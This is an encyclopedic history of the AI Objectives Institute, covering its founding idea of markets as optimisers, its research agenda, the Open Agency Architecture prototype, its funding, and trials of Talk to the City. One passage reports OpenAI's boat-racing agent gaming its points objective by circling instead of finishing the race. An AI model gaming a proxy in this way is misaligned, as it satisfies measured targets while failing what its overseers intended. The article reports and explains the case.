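# The AI Objectives Institute and Its Leadership Since Peter Eckersley

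## Peter Eckersley's founding idea, 2020 to 2022

The AI Objectives Institute (AOI) is a small nonprofit research lab that studies artificial intelligence together with the large institutions around it, chiefly markets and bureaucracies. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley co-founded it in 2021 and died the following year. A fundraising page titled *Ai Objectives Institute* describes its work as "decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI futures". AOI later became best known for Talk to the City, a tool that uses a language model to turn many people's written opinions into a report. AOI built it to support deliberation, in which people give reasons and may change their minds rather than only vote or answer a poll.

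Much of the institute's vocabulary comes from AI research. An objective function is the quantity that designers build or train an optimising system to increase, such as the score in a game. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals that people intend. A system can easily end up pursuing something else, because whoever writes its objective function has to pick something measurable, which is seldom exactly what anyone wanted. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. Eckersley's founding idea was to apply these terms to economies and governments as well as to software.

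### From web encryption to AI

Eckersley, an Australian, joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation in San Francisco, in 2006 and stayed for twelve years, according to *Peter Eckersley*, the Internet Hall of Fame's profile for his posthumous induction in 2023. His most consequential project there was Let's Encrypt, which he co-founded in 2012. Browsers trust a website's encrypted connection only if the site has a digital certificate, which site owners used to pay for and install by hand. Let's Encrypt issues certificates free and automatically, and by September 2022 it had validated them for more than 290 million domains. EFF wrote in its obituary that encrypted web traffic had become so common as to be nearly invisible, "thanks to the work Peter began".

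Several of his other projects worked in the same way. HTTPS Everywhere was a browser add-on that steered users to encrypted versions of websites, and Privacy Badger was one that blocked trackers. Panopticlick showed visitors how easily a site could recognise their browser. All of these tools were voluntary. Let's Encrypt made encryption cheap for websites, and a large part of the web adopted it. That history partly explains why Eckersley thought a small lab could change a very large system, though an economy is much harder to change than a certificate market.

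Eckersley was interested in redesigning markets from early on. His doctoral research in computer science and law at the University of Melbourne examined other ways of paying authors and artists that would allow file sharing to become legal. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies set up to work on good practice in AI, described this research when it announced him as its first Director of Research in 2018. It also listed among his interests how to "translate ethical and safety concerns into mathematical constraints", which is a fair description of what he later wanted to do for markets.

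He stayed at the Partnership until 2020. By then his technical work included SafeLife, a test environment for the safety of programs that learn by trial and reward, and studies of whether powerful optimising systems should be uncertain about their ethical objectives. On the second subject, FOSS Force (2022) quoted his former colleague Seth Schoen as crediting him with showing that human values probably cannot be systematised to give a clear and consistent answer in every situation. If Schoen's summary is right, nobody can write down a complete objective function for society, because such a function assigns a number to every outcome and so ranks them all. Eckersley therefore came to his new institute with a reason to doubt that anyone could fully specify what an economy is for.

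Accounts of the founding differ. In *About Peter Eckersley*, Eckersley described himself as co-founder and Chief Scientist and gave the institute's subject as AI and "transformations of capitalism". Brittney Gallagher was also among AOI's leaders. The founding is usually dated to 2021, which fits his departure from the Partnership the year before. According to EFF's memorial page, *Peter Eckersley*, he left EFF in 2018 and founded AOI to draw attention to malicious uses of AI. This account omits his two years at the Partnership and fits poorly with everything he wrote about the institute. Dark Reading's *Internet Security & Encryption Pioneer Peter Eckersley Passes at 43* repeats the claim about malicious use but draws on EFF's announcement, so it adds little independent support. Eckersley's own description deserves more weight. His concern was what systems optimise for when they work as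 designed, with or without a malicious user. The fundraising page dates AOI's nonprofit status to 2024, which probably reflects a later legal step, since the institute had been working for about three years by then.

### Markets as optimisers

The argument treats a market as a system that appears to maximize some quantity. Prices and profits steer many decisions at once, and firms that earn more tend to grow while others shrink. Eckersley, writing on the discussion site LessWrong, proposed that some bad outcomes of markets "can be thought of as missing components of the objective function", meaning the quantity being maximized. Clean air might be one such component, because people value it but no one pays factories for it.

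Eckersley said the idea implied "an algorithmic approach to whether and how to add those missing incentives", not dismantling markets or capitalism. Governments already try to add them through taxes, subsidies and regulation. Private bodies try through product labels or the environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets that some investors set for companies.

Each such addition is itself a measurable stand-in for something people care about, so it can fail by Goodhart's law. Eckersley thought AOI had at first underplayed this point, and he called such failures "deeply analogous to AI safety failures".

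An invented example, not Eckersley's own, can illustrate both halves of the argument. A factory sells its product at $10 a unit, and making *q* units costs *q*²/2 dollars. Its profit is 10*q* − *q*²/2, which peaks at ten units. Each unit also releases a kilogram of a pollutant that does $4 of harm to the neighbours. The factory doesn't pay for this harm, so the profit it maximises leaves out a term, −4*q*. A tax of $4 per kilogram adds that term, and the factory's most profitable output drops to six units.

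Now suppose inspectors can measure only what leaves the chimney, and the tax is based on that measurement. The factory can instead flush the pollutant into a river for $1 a kilogram, and each kilogram flushed does $6 of harm. Flushing costs less than the tax, so the factory flushes everything and makes nine units.

| Rule | Units made | Emissions on record (kg) | Profit before tax | Harm | Profit minus harm |
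|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 | 10 | $50 | $40 | $10 |
| $4 tax on every kilogram | 6 | 6 | $42 | $24 | $18 |
| $4 tax on the chimney reading | 9 | 0 | $40.50 | $54 | −$13.50 |

The badly aimed tax leaves people worse off than no tax, while the inspectors' figures look perfect. AI developers know this pattern well. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, using the game's points as its objective. The program learned to steer the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. In both cases somebody chose a proxy that looked reasonable, and an optimiser found the easiest way to satisfy it.

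Eckersley used the analogy to suggest that the left and right disagree about economic policy partly because they start from different estimates of how often markets optimise for the wrong thing and how often bureaucracies do damage by intervening. He thought it very likely that both happen, and he gave AOI the goal of making both less frequent.

Little of the economics here is new. Economists have recommended taxes on unpriced harms for a century, and Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. Others had also linked economics and AI. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* argues that aligning AI is a special case of a larger problem built into the structure of capitalism. The Foresight Institute's *Seminar on Artificial General Intelligences & Corporations* started from the observation that people have experience in aligning organisations with their goals but do not yet know how to align artificial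 general intelligence. AOI added a research programme in which lessons from each field might apply to the other. It later expressed the hope that solutions to problems in technical systems "may generalize to the dynamics of social systems, or vice versa". This remains a hope unless someone can show a method that works better in one kind of system because of what people learned from the other.

### The exchange on LessWrong

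In late 2021 Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who had helped evaluate applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, published a long post about that process on LessWrong. The fund gives grants to projects that aim to reduce risks to humanity's long-term survival. Mowshowitz criticised AOI, one of the organisations discussed in the post, and accused it of having a political agenda.

Eckersley replied in the comments that AOI had most likely not explained its thinking well, but that Mowshowitz might have "deep and reasonable criticisms" that the institute should take on board. He said the group was trying hard to avoid a political agenda and wanted input from people with different politics. He offered to talk with Mowshowitz to identify the reasons for any disagreement. He added that AOI did not want to take strong positions on which goals society should pursue, but might carefully take positions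 on how society should choose its economic goals.

Mowshowitz agreed to talk but did not withdraw the charge, replying that if AOI had no political agenda, its communications were highly misleading, because they seemed clearly to indicate one. Another commenter thought the vocabulary was part of the problem. In this commenter's view, talk of improving on capitalism makes readers suspect a Trojan horse, whereas *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about how institutions get stuck in bad arrangements, made a similar complaint in the language of academic economics without alarming anybody.

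That seems partly right, and "transformations of capitalism" was hardly a neutral phrase. But better wording would not have removed the difficulty altogether, because somebody has to decide which terms are missing. Eckersley half conceded this when he wrote of outcomes that are bad "on some people's preferences". Pollution is an easy case since almost nobody wants it. Income inequality is harder because some people regard it as a failure of the market and others as a by-product of the market working. An institute that stays out of party politics may still have to take a side on such questions to draw up its list of missing terms.

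The more searching objection came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose 1998 proposal for a digital currency, b-money, was a forerunner of Bitcoin, and who has long written about decision theory on LessWrong. Dai did not think the framing made sense, because a designer can set or change the objective function in an AI system's code, but a market has no place where anyone can do this. Dai wrote that a market is "just a group of people, each pursuing their own interests" and making voluntary trades, and that bad outcomes arise because the structure of the game makes it hard for them to reach Pareto efficiency, where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Dai also asked how well Eckersley knew the large economic literature on market and government failure, and how AOI's approach compared with it.

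Eckersley's LessWrong account shows only one comment, the one Dai was answering. It shows no reply to Dai's questions, though Eckersley may have replied in private.

Dai is right about the literal claim. Even *A market is a neural network*, which compares the flow of money through firms to the way a neural network passes corrections back through its layers, leaves open "whether satisfying consumer demand is like maximizing a well-defined function". In general it is not. Economists have shown that the combined demand of many different consumers need not behave like that of a single consistent person, so there may be no single quantity that the market as a whole increases.

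The factory example, however, works without such a quantity. It requires only a firm that maximises its own profit and a government that can change what counts towards that profit. Each participant in a market has its own objective function, which a tax can change. Put this way, the first half of Eckersley's argument still holds, but as ordinary economics, and it is less novel than the original version. The half about Goodhart's law is almost unaffected, because it requires only a measured target and people who respond to it.

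The comparison between repairing a market and repairing a misprogrammed machine fails because restoring one missing term does not always bring a market closer to what people want. Dai pointed Eckersley to writing on the "second best", the economists' name for the problem of what to do when a full optimum is out of reach. Its central result is that correcting one distortion while others remain can make matters worse. For example, a monopolist that already produces too little in order to keep its prices up may produce even less under a pollution tax, and the loss to buyers can outweigh the benefit of cleaner air.

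Dai's diagnosis also points to different remedies. Two fishing fleets that empty a shared sea, for example, may both want fish next year, so each already puts a value on the stock. Each overfishes because it cannot count on the other to hold back. A tax on the catch might help, but so might an agreement both can trust, or a reliable way to find out what the other side would accept. The last two remedies work through coordination, and AOI's later work leans towards that kind. The post that introduced its research described failure to address existential risk as "a failure of social coordination", which is closer to Dai's account than to a missing term. There is no evidence that the exchange caused the change of emphasis. Eckersley's own doubts about systematising human values also point towards coordination, since people who cannot compute what they collectively want have to discuss it.

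Eckersley died in San Francisco on 2 September 2022, shortly after a diagnosis of colon cancer. Greenberg's WIRED article, *A privacy hero's final wish* (2023), presented the institute's continuing work as carrying out Eckersley's vision of steering AI toward "human flourishing". *AI Objectives Institute looks to course-correct AI development* (2023), a summary of that article by the privacy association IAPP, described the purpose as steering AI's objectives away from destructive forces such as the climate crisis, income inequality and rampant nationalism, without restraining AI's progress. Deger Turan, an AI entrepreneur, had signed on to lead that work.

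## Deger Turan's presidency and the research agenda of 2023

Turan, who had worked at Cerebra Technologies, took over as AOI's president. Eckersley had left a way of thinking about markets and AI, but Turan and the staff still had to decide which problems a small lab could usefully work on.

AOI set out its research agenda in early 2023, in a whitepaper called *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization* and in a post introducing its research. The comparison of markets with AI remained, but as one topic among several. The guiding principle was now differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones.

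### Choosing what to build first

The AI Objectives Institute took the principle largely from a 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues. It thought the approach suited AI because it works at any stage of a technology's development and doesn't require perfect predictions of the technology's effects. A lab can also follow it without fighting existing incentives. AOI had moved somewhat away from Eckersley's plan to change incentives, though it presented the two strategies as complementary.

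Somebody still has to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, which is often hard. A program that detects machine-written text can help a developer train a model that evades detection. Software that sorts thousands of opinions can help a council learn what residents need or help a government find its critics. The principle can work even if people misjudge the size of a technology's effect, but it fails if they often misjudge whether that effect is protective or harmful.

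AOI sorted the technologies it wanted to speed up into three categories:

- Safer and more governable kinds of AI system. This category includes results from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.
- Support for "civilizational resilience", meaning technologies that help people notice threats, defend themselves and make informed decisions. AOI's examples were tools for identifying machine-generated content and tools that help people clarify what they want.
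- Early experiments in fitting powerful AI into society, which AOI called "prefiguration". People would try out arrangements on a small scale and keep the ability to correct them, before AI transforms society.

AOI planned a paper that would model the choice of what to develop as a repeated game. In each round, a civilisation uses some of its capabilities, and this either enhances or depletes its autonomy in later rounds. That autonomy affects how responsibly the civilisation can use whatever comes next.

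A made-up example shows why the order in which a society adopts technologies matters. Suppose autonomy starts at 1 and multiplies the benefit a society gets from any technology. Highly personalised advertising brings 10 units of benefit and then halves autonomy. A reliable fact-checking system brings 4 units and then raises autonomy by half. A society that adopts the advertising first gets 10 + 4 × 0.5 = 12 units, while one that adopts the fact-checking first gets 4 + 10 × 1.5 = 19. Both end with the same technologies and an autonomy of 0.75.

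AOI wanted to use such a model to find properties of the world worth protecting. Its example was justified confidence that the information people get from algorithms is usually true, since without that confidence people lose their means of telling true from false.

But the game AOI described has a single player, "civilization", which chooses its moves. Real technologies come from rival companies and states, and the firm selling the advertising has no reason to wait for the fact-checkers. A model with one player can show which order would be best but not how anyone would bring it about. Wei Dai made the same point about markets.

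AOI organised its work into three research avenues. Sociotechnical alignment covered work on keeping AI systems and the institutions that use them governable together. Scalable coordination meant making cooperation and deliberation work for larger groups, and included Talk to the City. Human autonomy covered research on preserving people's ability to direct their own lives. AOI compared humanity to a team in an escape room that is short of time and has to solve the puzzles, keep talking to one another and think clearly.

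AOI also ruled out research on scaling up the models it used. It called progress in technical alignment and interpretability essential, but planned no research in those fields except where it related to integrating AI with social systems. This was a sensible division of labour for a small nonprofit, since training large models costs far more than AOI ever raised and other labs already had interpretability teams. But it left AOI dependent on companies' models whose inner workings it did not plan to study for their own sake.

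AOI soon questioned its own vocabulary too. In *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, Grietzer (2024) argued on AOI's behalf that the usual vocabulary of "AI alignment" creates bias and confusion, and described AOI's purpose as directing AI's impact towards human autonomy and flourishing. The sociotechnical work kept its name. Turan and two AOI colleagues, Colleen McKenzie and Bruno Marnette, later wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues) with eleven researchers from other organisations.

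### From deliberation to existential risk

AOI gave four reasons to expect that the agenda would make a difference. It argued that better governance is one of the best ways to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It held that making AI good for people takes more than solving technical alignment, because societies have to work out what they want from AI. It also claimed that governing AI well will require kinds of engineering that large AI companies are unlikely to pursue, and that socially useful work done now will shape how later AI develops.

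Much depends on the first claim, in which AOI wrote that it expected improvements to "public deliberation and global coordination systems" to reduce existential risk. AOI offered no evidence for this, and public deliberation is quite different from global coordination. For example, a town can deliberate well about its budget while two countries race to build the same weapon.

Whether talking helps depends on why people are failing to cooperate. A good discussion may be enough for the two fishing fleets described earlier. But if each fleet would rather keep fishing whatever the other does, they can understand each other perfectly and still overfish. They then need an agreement with inspections and penalties. Competition between AI developers probably involves some of both problems.

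Public deliberation could still help in the harder case, though less directly. Citizens who have thought a question through may press for a law, and a law can bind competitors who don't trust one another. This would lower the risk from AI only if the public wants measures that reduce it and the people with power over AI act on what the public concluded. The public may not want such measures, and a country that becomes better at reaching agreement may agree to build dangerous systems faster.

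The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is good evidence that states can coordinate against a global danger. Scientists, diplomats and chemical companies did most of the coordinating, so the protocol supports AOI's hopes for global coordination much more than its hopes for public deliberation. AOI's expectation is plausible, but a trial showing that a tool improves discussion in a city or a union would test only the first step.

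### The Open Agency Architecture

AOI's most ambitious technical project was a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), an alignment proposal that David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, had published in December 2022. Many AI systems use one large model to take in a problem and produce an answer. An open agency divides the work among separate human and AI components. Each component has a limited job that others can verify, and people oversee the points where the components connect. A fault in one component should then do less damage than a fault in a system that does everything.

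In May 2023, Turan, Collins and colleagues set out the plan for the prototype in *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*. They divided a collective decision into four steps and proposed a simple version of each.

The first is to list the options. Experts or policymakers describe in ordinary language what, for example, a city could do with its money, and a language model translates this into code that defines the variables and limits precisely. In a more cautious variant, the model only picks a template, such as "resource allocation", and fills in the numbers. An ordinary script then writes the code.

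Next, someone has to predict what each option would lead to. In the simplest version, a panel of experts does this, using simulations where they exist. Later versions would turn the experts' estimates into a formal model that software can check. Turan and colleagues acknowledged a serious difficulty: the checking software they had in mind handles a finite number of states, while quantities such as cost or temperature vary continuously. Dividing each quantity into steps makes the number of combinations grow very quickly, and ten quantities with ten steps each already give ten billion states. They thought a mature OAA might need a new programming language.

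The third step is to ask people what they care about and turn the answers into numbers. If a participant names fairness, for example, the system might propose the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and then ask how much weight to give it. In the last step, a bargaining procedure combines everyone's numbers into a decision. Davidad had already written code for the two-person case.

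The procedure is Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash. Suppose two residents, Ana and Ben, have to choose one project for their street and rate the options from 0 to 10 (the example is invented):

| | Library | Playground | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 6 |

If they can't agree, a coin toss decides which of them chooses alone. Each then gets a favourite half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth 5 on average. Nash bargaining selects the outcome with the largest product of the two people's gains over this fallback. The park gives Ana a gain of 3 and Ben a gain of 1, for a product of 3. A lottery with a 15/16 chance of the park and a 1/16 chance of the playground gives Ana an expected 7.5 and Ben 6.25, which raises the product slightly to 2.5 × 1.25, or 3.125. For this reason, Turan and colleagues wanted the software to search over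 lotteries when the options don't vary continuously.

Ben can do better still by lying. If he rates the park at 5 instead of 6, the best lottery according to the reported ratings gives the playground a 3/16 chance. Ben's true expected value rises to 6.75, and Ana's falls to 6.5. This is an example of Goodhart's law in a system meant to serve people's real objectives. The Gini coefficient has a similar weakness, because it measures only part of what people mean by fairness. If Eckersley was right that human values resist systematising, the third step is the hardest, and better software will not remove the difficulty.

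Turan and colleagues hoped OAA would find early uses in allocating funds, participatory budgeting and managing electricity grids. They recognised that developers might resist it because formal modelling and verification would slow them down. The delay would leave more time for safety work if every major lab accepted it, but if only some did, the others might go ahead with something riskier. A working prototype was meant to make a joint commitment more likely by showing that the approach was feasible.

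The simplest prototype would have shown little about this. A panel of experts, some translation by a language model and a bargaining program could make a useful tool for committees, but OAA's promised safety depends on the formal world model and on verified AI components, which come later or belong to parallel projects. AOI also said it would start by demonstrating that OAA's modular design could match or "even outcompete" monolithic models in limited learning environments. That goal fits awkwardly with its decision to avoid capabilities research, since a modular design that beat existing models would itself be a small advance in capabilities.

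Later work on the open agency architecture (OAA) did not centre on AOI. In March 2024 davidad added a note to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* calling the original draft largely outdated. Its replacement was Safeguarded AI, his programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. He stopped using the name OAA but still regarded the new programme as an open agency architecture. By April 2024 LessWrong's reference page *Open Agency Architecture* named another nonprofit, Atlas Computing, as the intended home for OAA. AOI's own prototype appears to have gone no further than early work.

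### The smaller projects

Moral Mirror was an AI prototype for journaling and self-discovery. It is probably the project AOI first called Mindful Mirror. It belonged to the human autonomy avenue, on the theory that people who understand their own aims are harder to manipulate. It could also weaken autonomy if users came to rely on it to tell them what they value. To find out which effect is larger, AOI would have had to compare its users with people who kept an ordinary diary.

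Lucid Lens was meant to help people understand the source and intent of the content they come across. Intent is harder to identify than source, because a publisher can attach a record of where a photograph came from, but intent has to be interpreted. A language model that guesses at it may confidently mislead readers. Neither Moral Mirror nor Lucid Lens seems to have gone beyond a prototype.

AOI's research on values produced a workshop paper at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. In *Value as Semantics*, Anna Leshinskaya and Aleksandr Chakroff examined how large language models represent human moral and hedonic value, or how right or wrong and how pleasant or unpleasant people find things. This work is close to the interpretability research that AOI had mostly set aside. It also bears on Moral Mirror and OAA, which both need a model to handle human values sensibly, though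 a model may represent those values well without acting on them.

### Funding

AOI's five known grants total $2,327,000. Four appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations, and the other came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

| Funder and round | Amount | Receiving charity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, second half of 2021 | $485,000 | Foresight Institute | General support |
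| Survival and Flourishing Fund, first half of 2023 | $492,000 | The Goodly Institute | General support |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2023 | $500,000 | Not listed | Talk to the City and Moral Mirror |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $538,000 | AOI | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | $312,000 | AOI | General support |

These are the amounts the funders recommended, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that some grants may fall through. The first two grants are close in size but separate, and the fund made the first while Eckersley was alive. The second included a $140,000 advance, according to the fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). Other charities received the early grants on AOI's behalf, which is consistent with its nonprofit status dating from 2024.

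Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, funded all four of the fund's grants. He therefore provided almost four fifths of AOI's known funding.

The grants are weak evidence of how experts in general rated AOI, because the fund's method, the S-Process, is designed to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. Each evaluator states how valuable additional money would be for each applicant, and software turns these statements into recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of AOI, was one of six evaluators in the round that produced AOI's first grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Turan and colleagues cited the S-Process as a real example of the kind of decision OAA might formalise.

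The same pattern is clearer in the 2024 round, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) breaks each grant down by panel. A three-person panel on fairness recommended $419,000 for AOI, and a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's valuations added $119,000. The six-person main panel, which included Turan, recommended nothing for AOI, and neither did a panel on freedom that included Mowshowitz. The fund lists no grant to AOI in 2025, and its 2026 grant was the smallest of the five.

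## How Talk to the City works and what its first trials showed, 2023 to 2024

Anyone who wants to know what a large group thinks usually has to choose between breadth and depth. A poll can reach thousands of people but records only their answers to narrow questions somebody else wrote. Interviews and focus groups bring out people's reasons, but they stay small because an analyst has to read every transcript. Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, argued that language models could ease this trade-off because they process large amounts of free text quickly and cheaply. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, regards AI as a "partial but meaningful solution".

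A vote's result can be nearly useless without the voters' reasons. If most of a town votes against a new car park, some of those voters may want fewer cars and others a bigger car park. In *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, McKenzie added that people change their minds and that preferences are hard to combine. For example, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

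Talk to the City was AOI's main attempt to collect reasons on a large scale. Anders Sandberg, a former researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, recalls that the idea came from Eckersley. This is one person's memory, but it fits Eckersley's doubts about writing down what a society values. He could not have had much part in the design itself, because the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), which describes the tool and its limits, dates the design work from February 2023, five months after his death.

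### From simulated speakers to quotations

AOI first planned to group people's answers by viewpoint and create a chatbot for each group that a policymaker could question. It described the result as a simulation of a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people meet to discuss public policy.

To find the groups, the early tool placed arguments on a map. A language model extracted the arguments from each answer, and another model turned each argument into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Because embeddings have too many dimensions to picture, a program called UMAP reduced each one to a position on a flat map, keeping close neighbours close where possible. Another program, HDBSCAN, marked crowded regions separated by emptier space as clusters. In *Talk to the City*, a user's notes on the tool, nishio writes that this method finds clusters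 of different densities and does not depend much on the exact settings.

Such a map is easy to misread because embeddings tend to capture a text's topic better than its stance. For example, "build the bypass" and "never build the bypass" may well land next to each other. A cluster can therefore contain opposing opinions on the same topic, in which case a chatbot speaking for it has no single view to express.

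For the chatbot, the software gave a language model everything in a cluster, and the model answered on the cluster's behalf. Turan demonstrated it to Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, in a meeting recorded in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*. Turan asked whether the AI would represent the community accurately, then answered, "Not necessarily. Probably not."

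Taiwanese officials showed less doubt in public. In *Democratizing AI*, a speech to a European conference, ministry official Huang (2023) said that people could talk to a "virtual collective opinion leader". Tang spoke of having a conversation with participants' "avatar". Turan, however, had noticed that people who tried the chatbots didn't know what to ask. When he instead connected Michigan interviewees who disagreed with one another, the conversation worked well. He wanted to keep the chat feature in a separate research version, partly because it might put off people who didn't trust AI to speak for anyone.

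Quoting participants is safer than simulating them with a chatbot, because readers can check a quotation. A chatbot produces sentences that no participant said, and if it softens an angry complaint or invents a compromise, readers can't tell without going back to the original answers. A quotation under a summary lets them judge whether the summary is fair. Quotations can still mislead if the software picks an unusual remark or leaves out a whole point of view.

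Turan and McKenzie also worried that training a model to be less offensive might lead it to tone down opinions that some participants hold but most people find immoral. A faithful report has to include those opinions too.

### The 2024 pipeline

By 2024 a language model was doing the sorting as well. The input is a spreadsheet file with a comment and an identifying number in each row. GainForest's *Talk to the City*, a slightly later copy of AOI's code, also has optional columns for a speaker's name, a video link and a timestamp. As Turan and McKenzie described it, the process then has four steps:

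1. The model reads all the answers and drafts a list of topics, each with subtopics.
2. It goes through the answers one by one and extracts claims, each a short statement of one opinion. It files each claim under a subtopic, together with the words it came from.
3. It compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those that mean the same thing, keeping the quotations from both.
4. The software puts the topics with the most claims first and produces a web page with charts.

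The report can also suggest why groups of respondents disagree. Tang thought this was essential and told Turan that without it the tool would be "just a glorified focus group".

In an invented example of the steps, a town asks four residents what would improve its centre. The model drafts two topics, transport and public space, with evening buses and lighting as their respective subtopics.

| Answer | Extracted claim | Subtopic |
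|---|---|---|
| Asha: "The last bus goes at seven, so I had to turn down an evening job." | Buses should run later | Evening buses |
| Ben: "Run the buses later. I finish work at nine." | Buses should run later | Evening buses |
| Carla: "The square is too dark to walk through at night." | The square needs better lighting | Lighting |
| Dev: "Late buses would be empty. Spend the money on street lights." | Late buses would attract too few passengers | Evening buses |
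| Dev, same answer | The town should spend more on street lights | Lighting |

The model merges Asha's claim with Ben's, and Carla's with Dev's second. The report lists transport first, with two claims, and then public space, with one: "The town centre needs better lighting." According to the report, the disagreement about buses seems to depend on how many people would use them, which the council could find out by running a trial.

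The example also shows how the process can lose information. Asha never asked for later buses. The model inferred that request from her complaint, and readers learn about her lost job only if the report quotes enough of her answer. Carla complained specifically about the square, but a council that reads only the merged claim might put lights somewhere else.

Users can change the results considerably by editing the instructions for each step, for example to set the number of topics, suggest themes, ask for longer quotations or make the model merge claims more readily. Turan and McKenzie argued that a model is a fairer analyst than a member of the group because it has no stake in the outcome. This is only partly convincing, since the person who writes the instructions may have a large one. If organisers published their instructions with the data, others could rerun the analysis to check whether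 the instructions had steered the results.

A Talk to the City report on about 100 paragraph-long answers usually cost less than $10, according to the AI Objectives Institute, so a tenants' association can afford an analysis that once required a research budget. The running time is listed in GainForest's copy of the code as 30 seconds to 15 minutes. Some users found it intimidating to upload a file and edit the instructions.

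AOI acknowledged that participants don't answer one another within Talk to the City, so a report can inform a deliberation but can't replace it. It also said that the results depend on the organiser reaching a representative sample, and warned against using the tool for secure voting.

### The Michigan interviews

The most careful early test was Heal Michigan, a project with Silent Cry, a nonprofit that serves formerly incarcerated people and their families. In the summer of 2023, the project recorded about eight hours of video interviews with 12 people, 10 of whom had been in prison, about their community's problems and possible solutions. Readers of the report could click on a claim to watch the person making it.

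GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, extracted 529 claims. Participants reviewed the claims drawn from their own interviews and flagged 26 of them, or 4.91%:

| Reason for flagging | Claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate summary | 7 | 1.3% |
| Wrong topic | 4 | 0.8% |
| Duplicate or other request for removal | 15 | 2.8% |

AOI corrected the 11 claims in the first two rows and removed the other 15. It called the removed share, 2.84%, the "revised error rate", though a participant may ask to remove an accurate claim. Six of the 12 participants flagged nothing, and one flagged five of 37 claims.

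This is a good result, and the reviewers were the right people to judge whether a summary matched what they meant. But they checked only the claims the model extracted. If it had missed half of what they said, the error rate could have been the same. To measure omissions, somebody would have to independently list the opinions in the interviews and count how many appeared in the report.

Every version of the report omitted at least one important story from its quotations about housing. A woman who couldn't find housing after her release moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the streets. She repaired it over several years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. Turan and McKenzie concluded that the model was better at finding broad themes than at picking out the details that make an issue human. This is a serious weakness in a project meant to build empathy.

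The AI Objectives Institute gave a worse figure for its reports in general, saying that up to 10% of extracted opinions repeated others or were under the wrong topic. The two figures are compatible, since one comes from a single closely supervised project and the other is an upper limit across several, but neither includes opinions that the tool failed to extract.

The reviewers found no invented claims. The more common fault was conflating related ideas. The model also used words that the community avoids, such as "convict", and left terms such as "prison gerrymandering" unexplained. All these results date from the GPT-4 era, and later models are much more capable, so the figures are a poor guide to the tool's accuracy now.

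### Recursive Public

In 2023, AOI ran a much larger project, Recursive Public, with the British think tank Chatham House and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese community of civic technologists. One of ten OpenAI grants for experiments in democratic input to AI funded the work. The project tested a different kind of consultation, meant to feed the results of one discussion into the next so that public advice could keep up with the technology.

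Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Polis groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that have support across the groups. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, reported these results:

| Cohort | People | Question | Statements with at least 70% agreement |
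|---|---|---|---|
| International | 528 | What should the priorities for governing AI be? | 307 of 389 (79%) |
| International youth | 327 | How should AI handle human rights where cultures and laws differ? | 2 of 51 (4%) |
| Taiwan | 212 | The same question as the youth cohort | 43 of 75 (57%) |

Devine and colleagues suggested that people agree on broad questions about AI but may disagree on narrower ones. Some of the broad statements are easy to agree with. For example, 77 people agreed and three disagreed that the public needs education about the benefits and limitations of generative AI. In the youth cohort, by contrast, 144 agreed and 106 disagreed that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' religious traditions.

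The Taiwanese results don't fully fit this explanation, because that cohort answered the narrower question and still agreed on more than half of its statements. Who took part probably mattered as well, since people from one country may find it easier to agree on how AI should treat cultural differences than young people from many countries do.

None of the cohorts was a representative sample. The organisers recruited through websites, newsletters and their own networks, and participants chose to join. In the international cohort, about 65% were men, just over half lived in the United Kingdom, and just over half worked in or around AI. The consultation was also not tied to a decision. It ended with a report to OpenAI, the participants and the public, whereas earlier vTaiwan consultations could lead to legislation.

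The agreement figures come entirely from Polis votes. Talk to the City mapped the ideas in the international cohort's statements. The organisers used it because they wanted to see which subjects people from different groups agreed on, whereas Polis would have sorted people into a few groups. The map had nine clusters, including digital rights, geopolitics and AI's harm to the environment.

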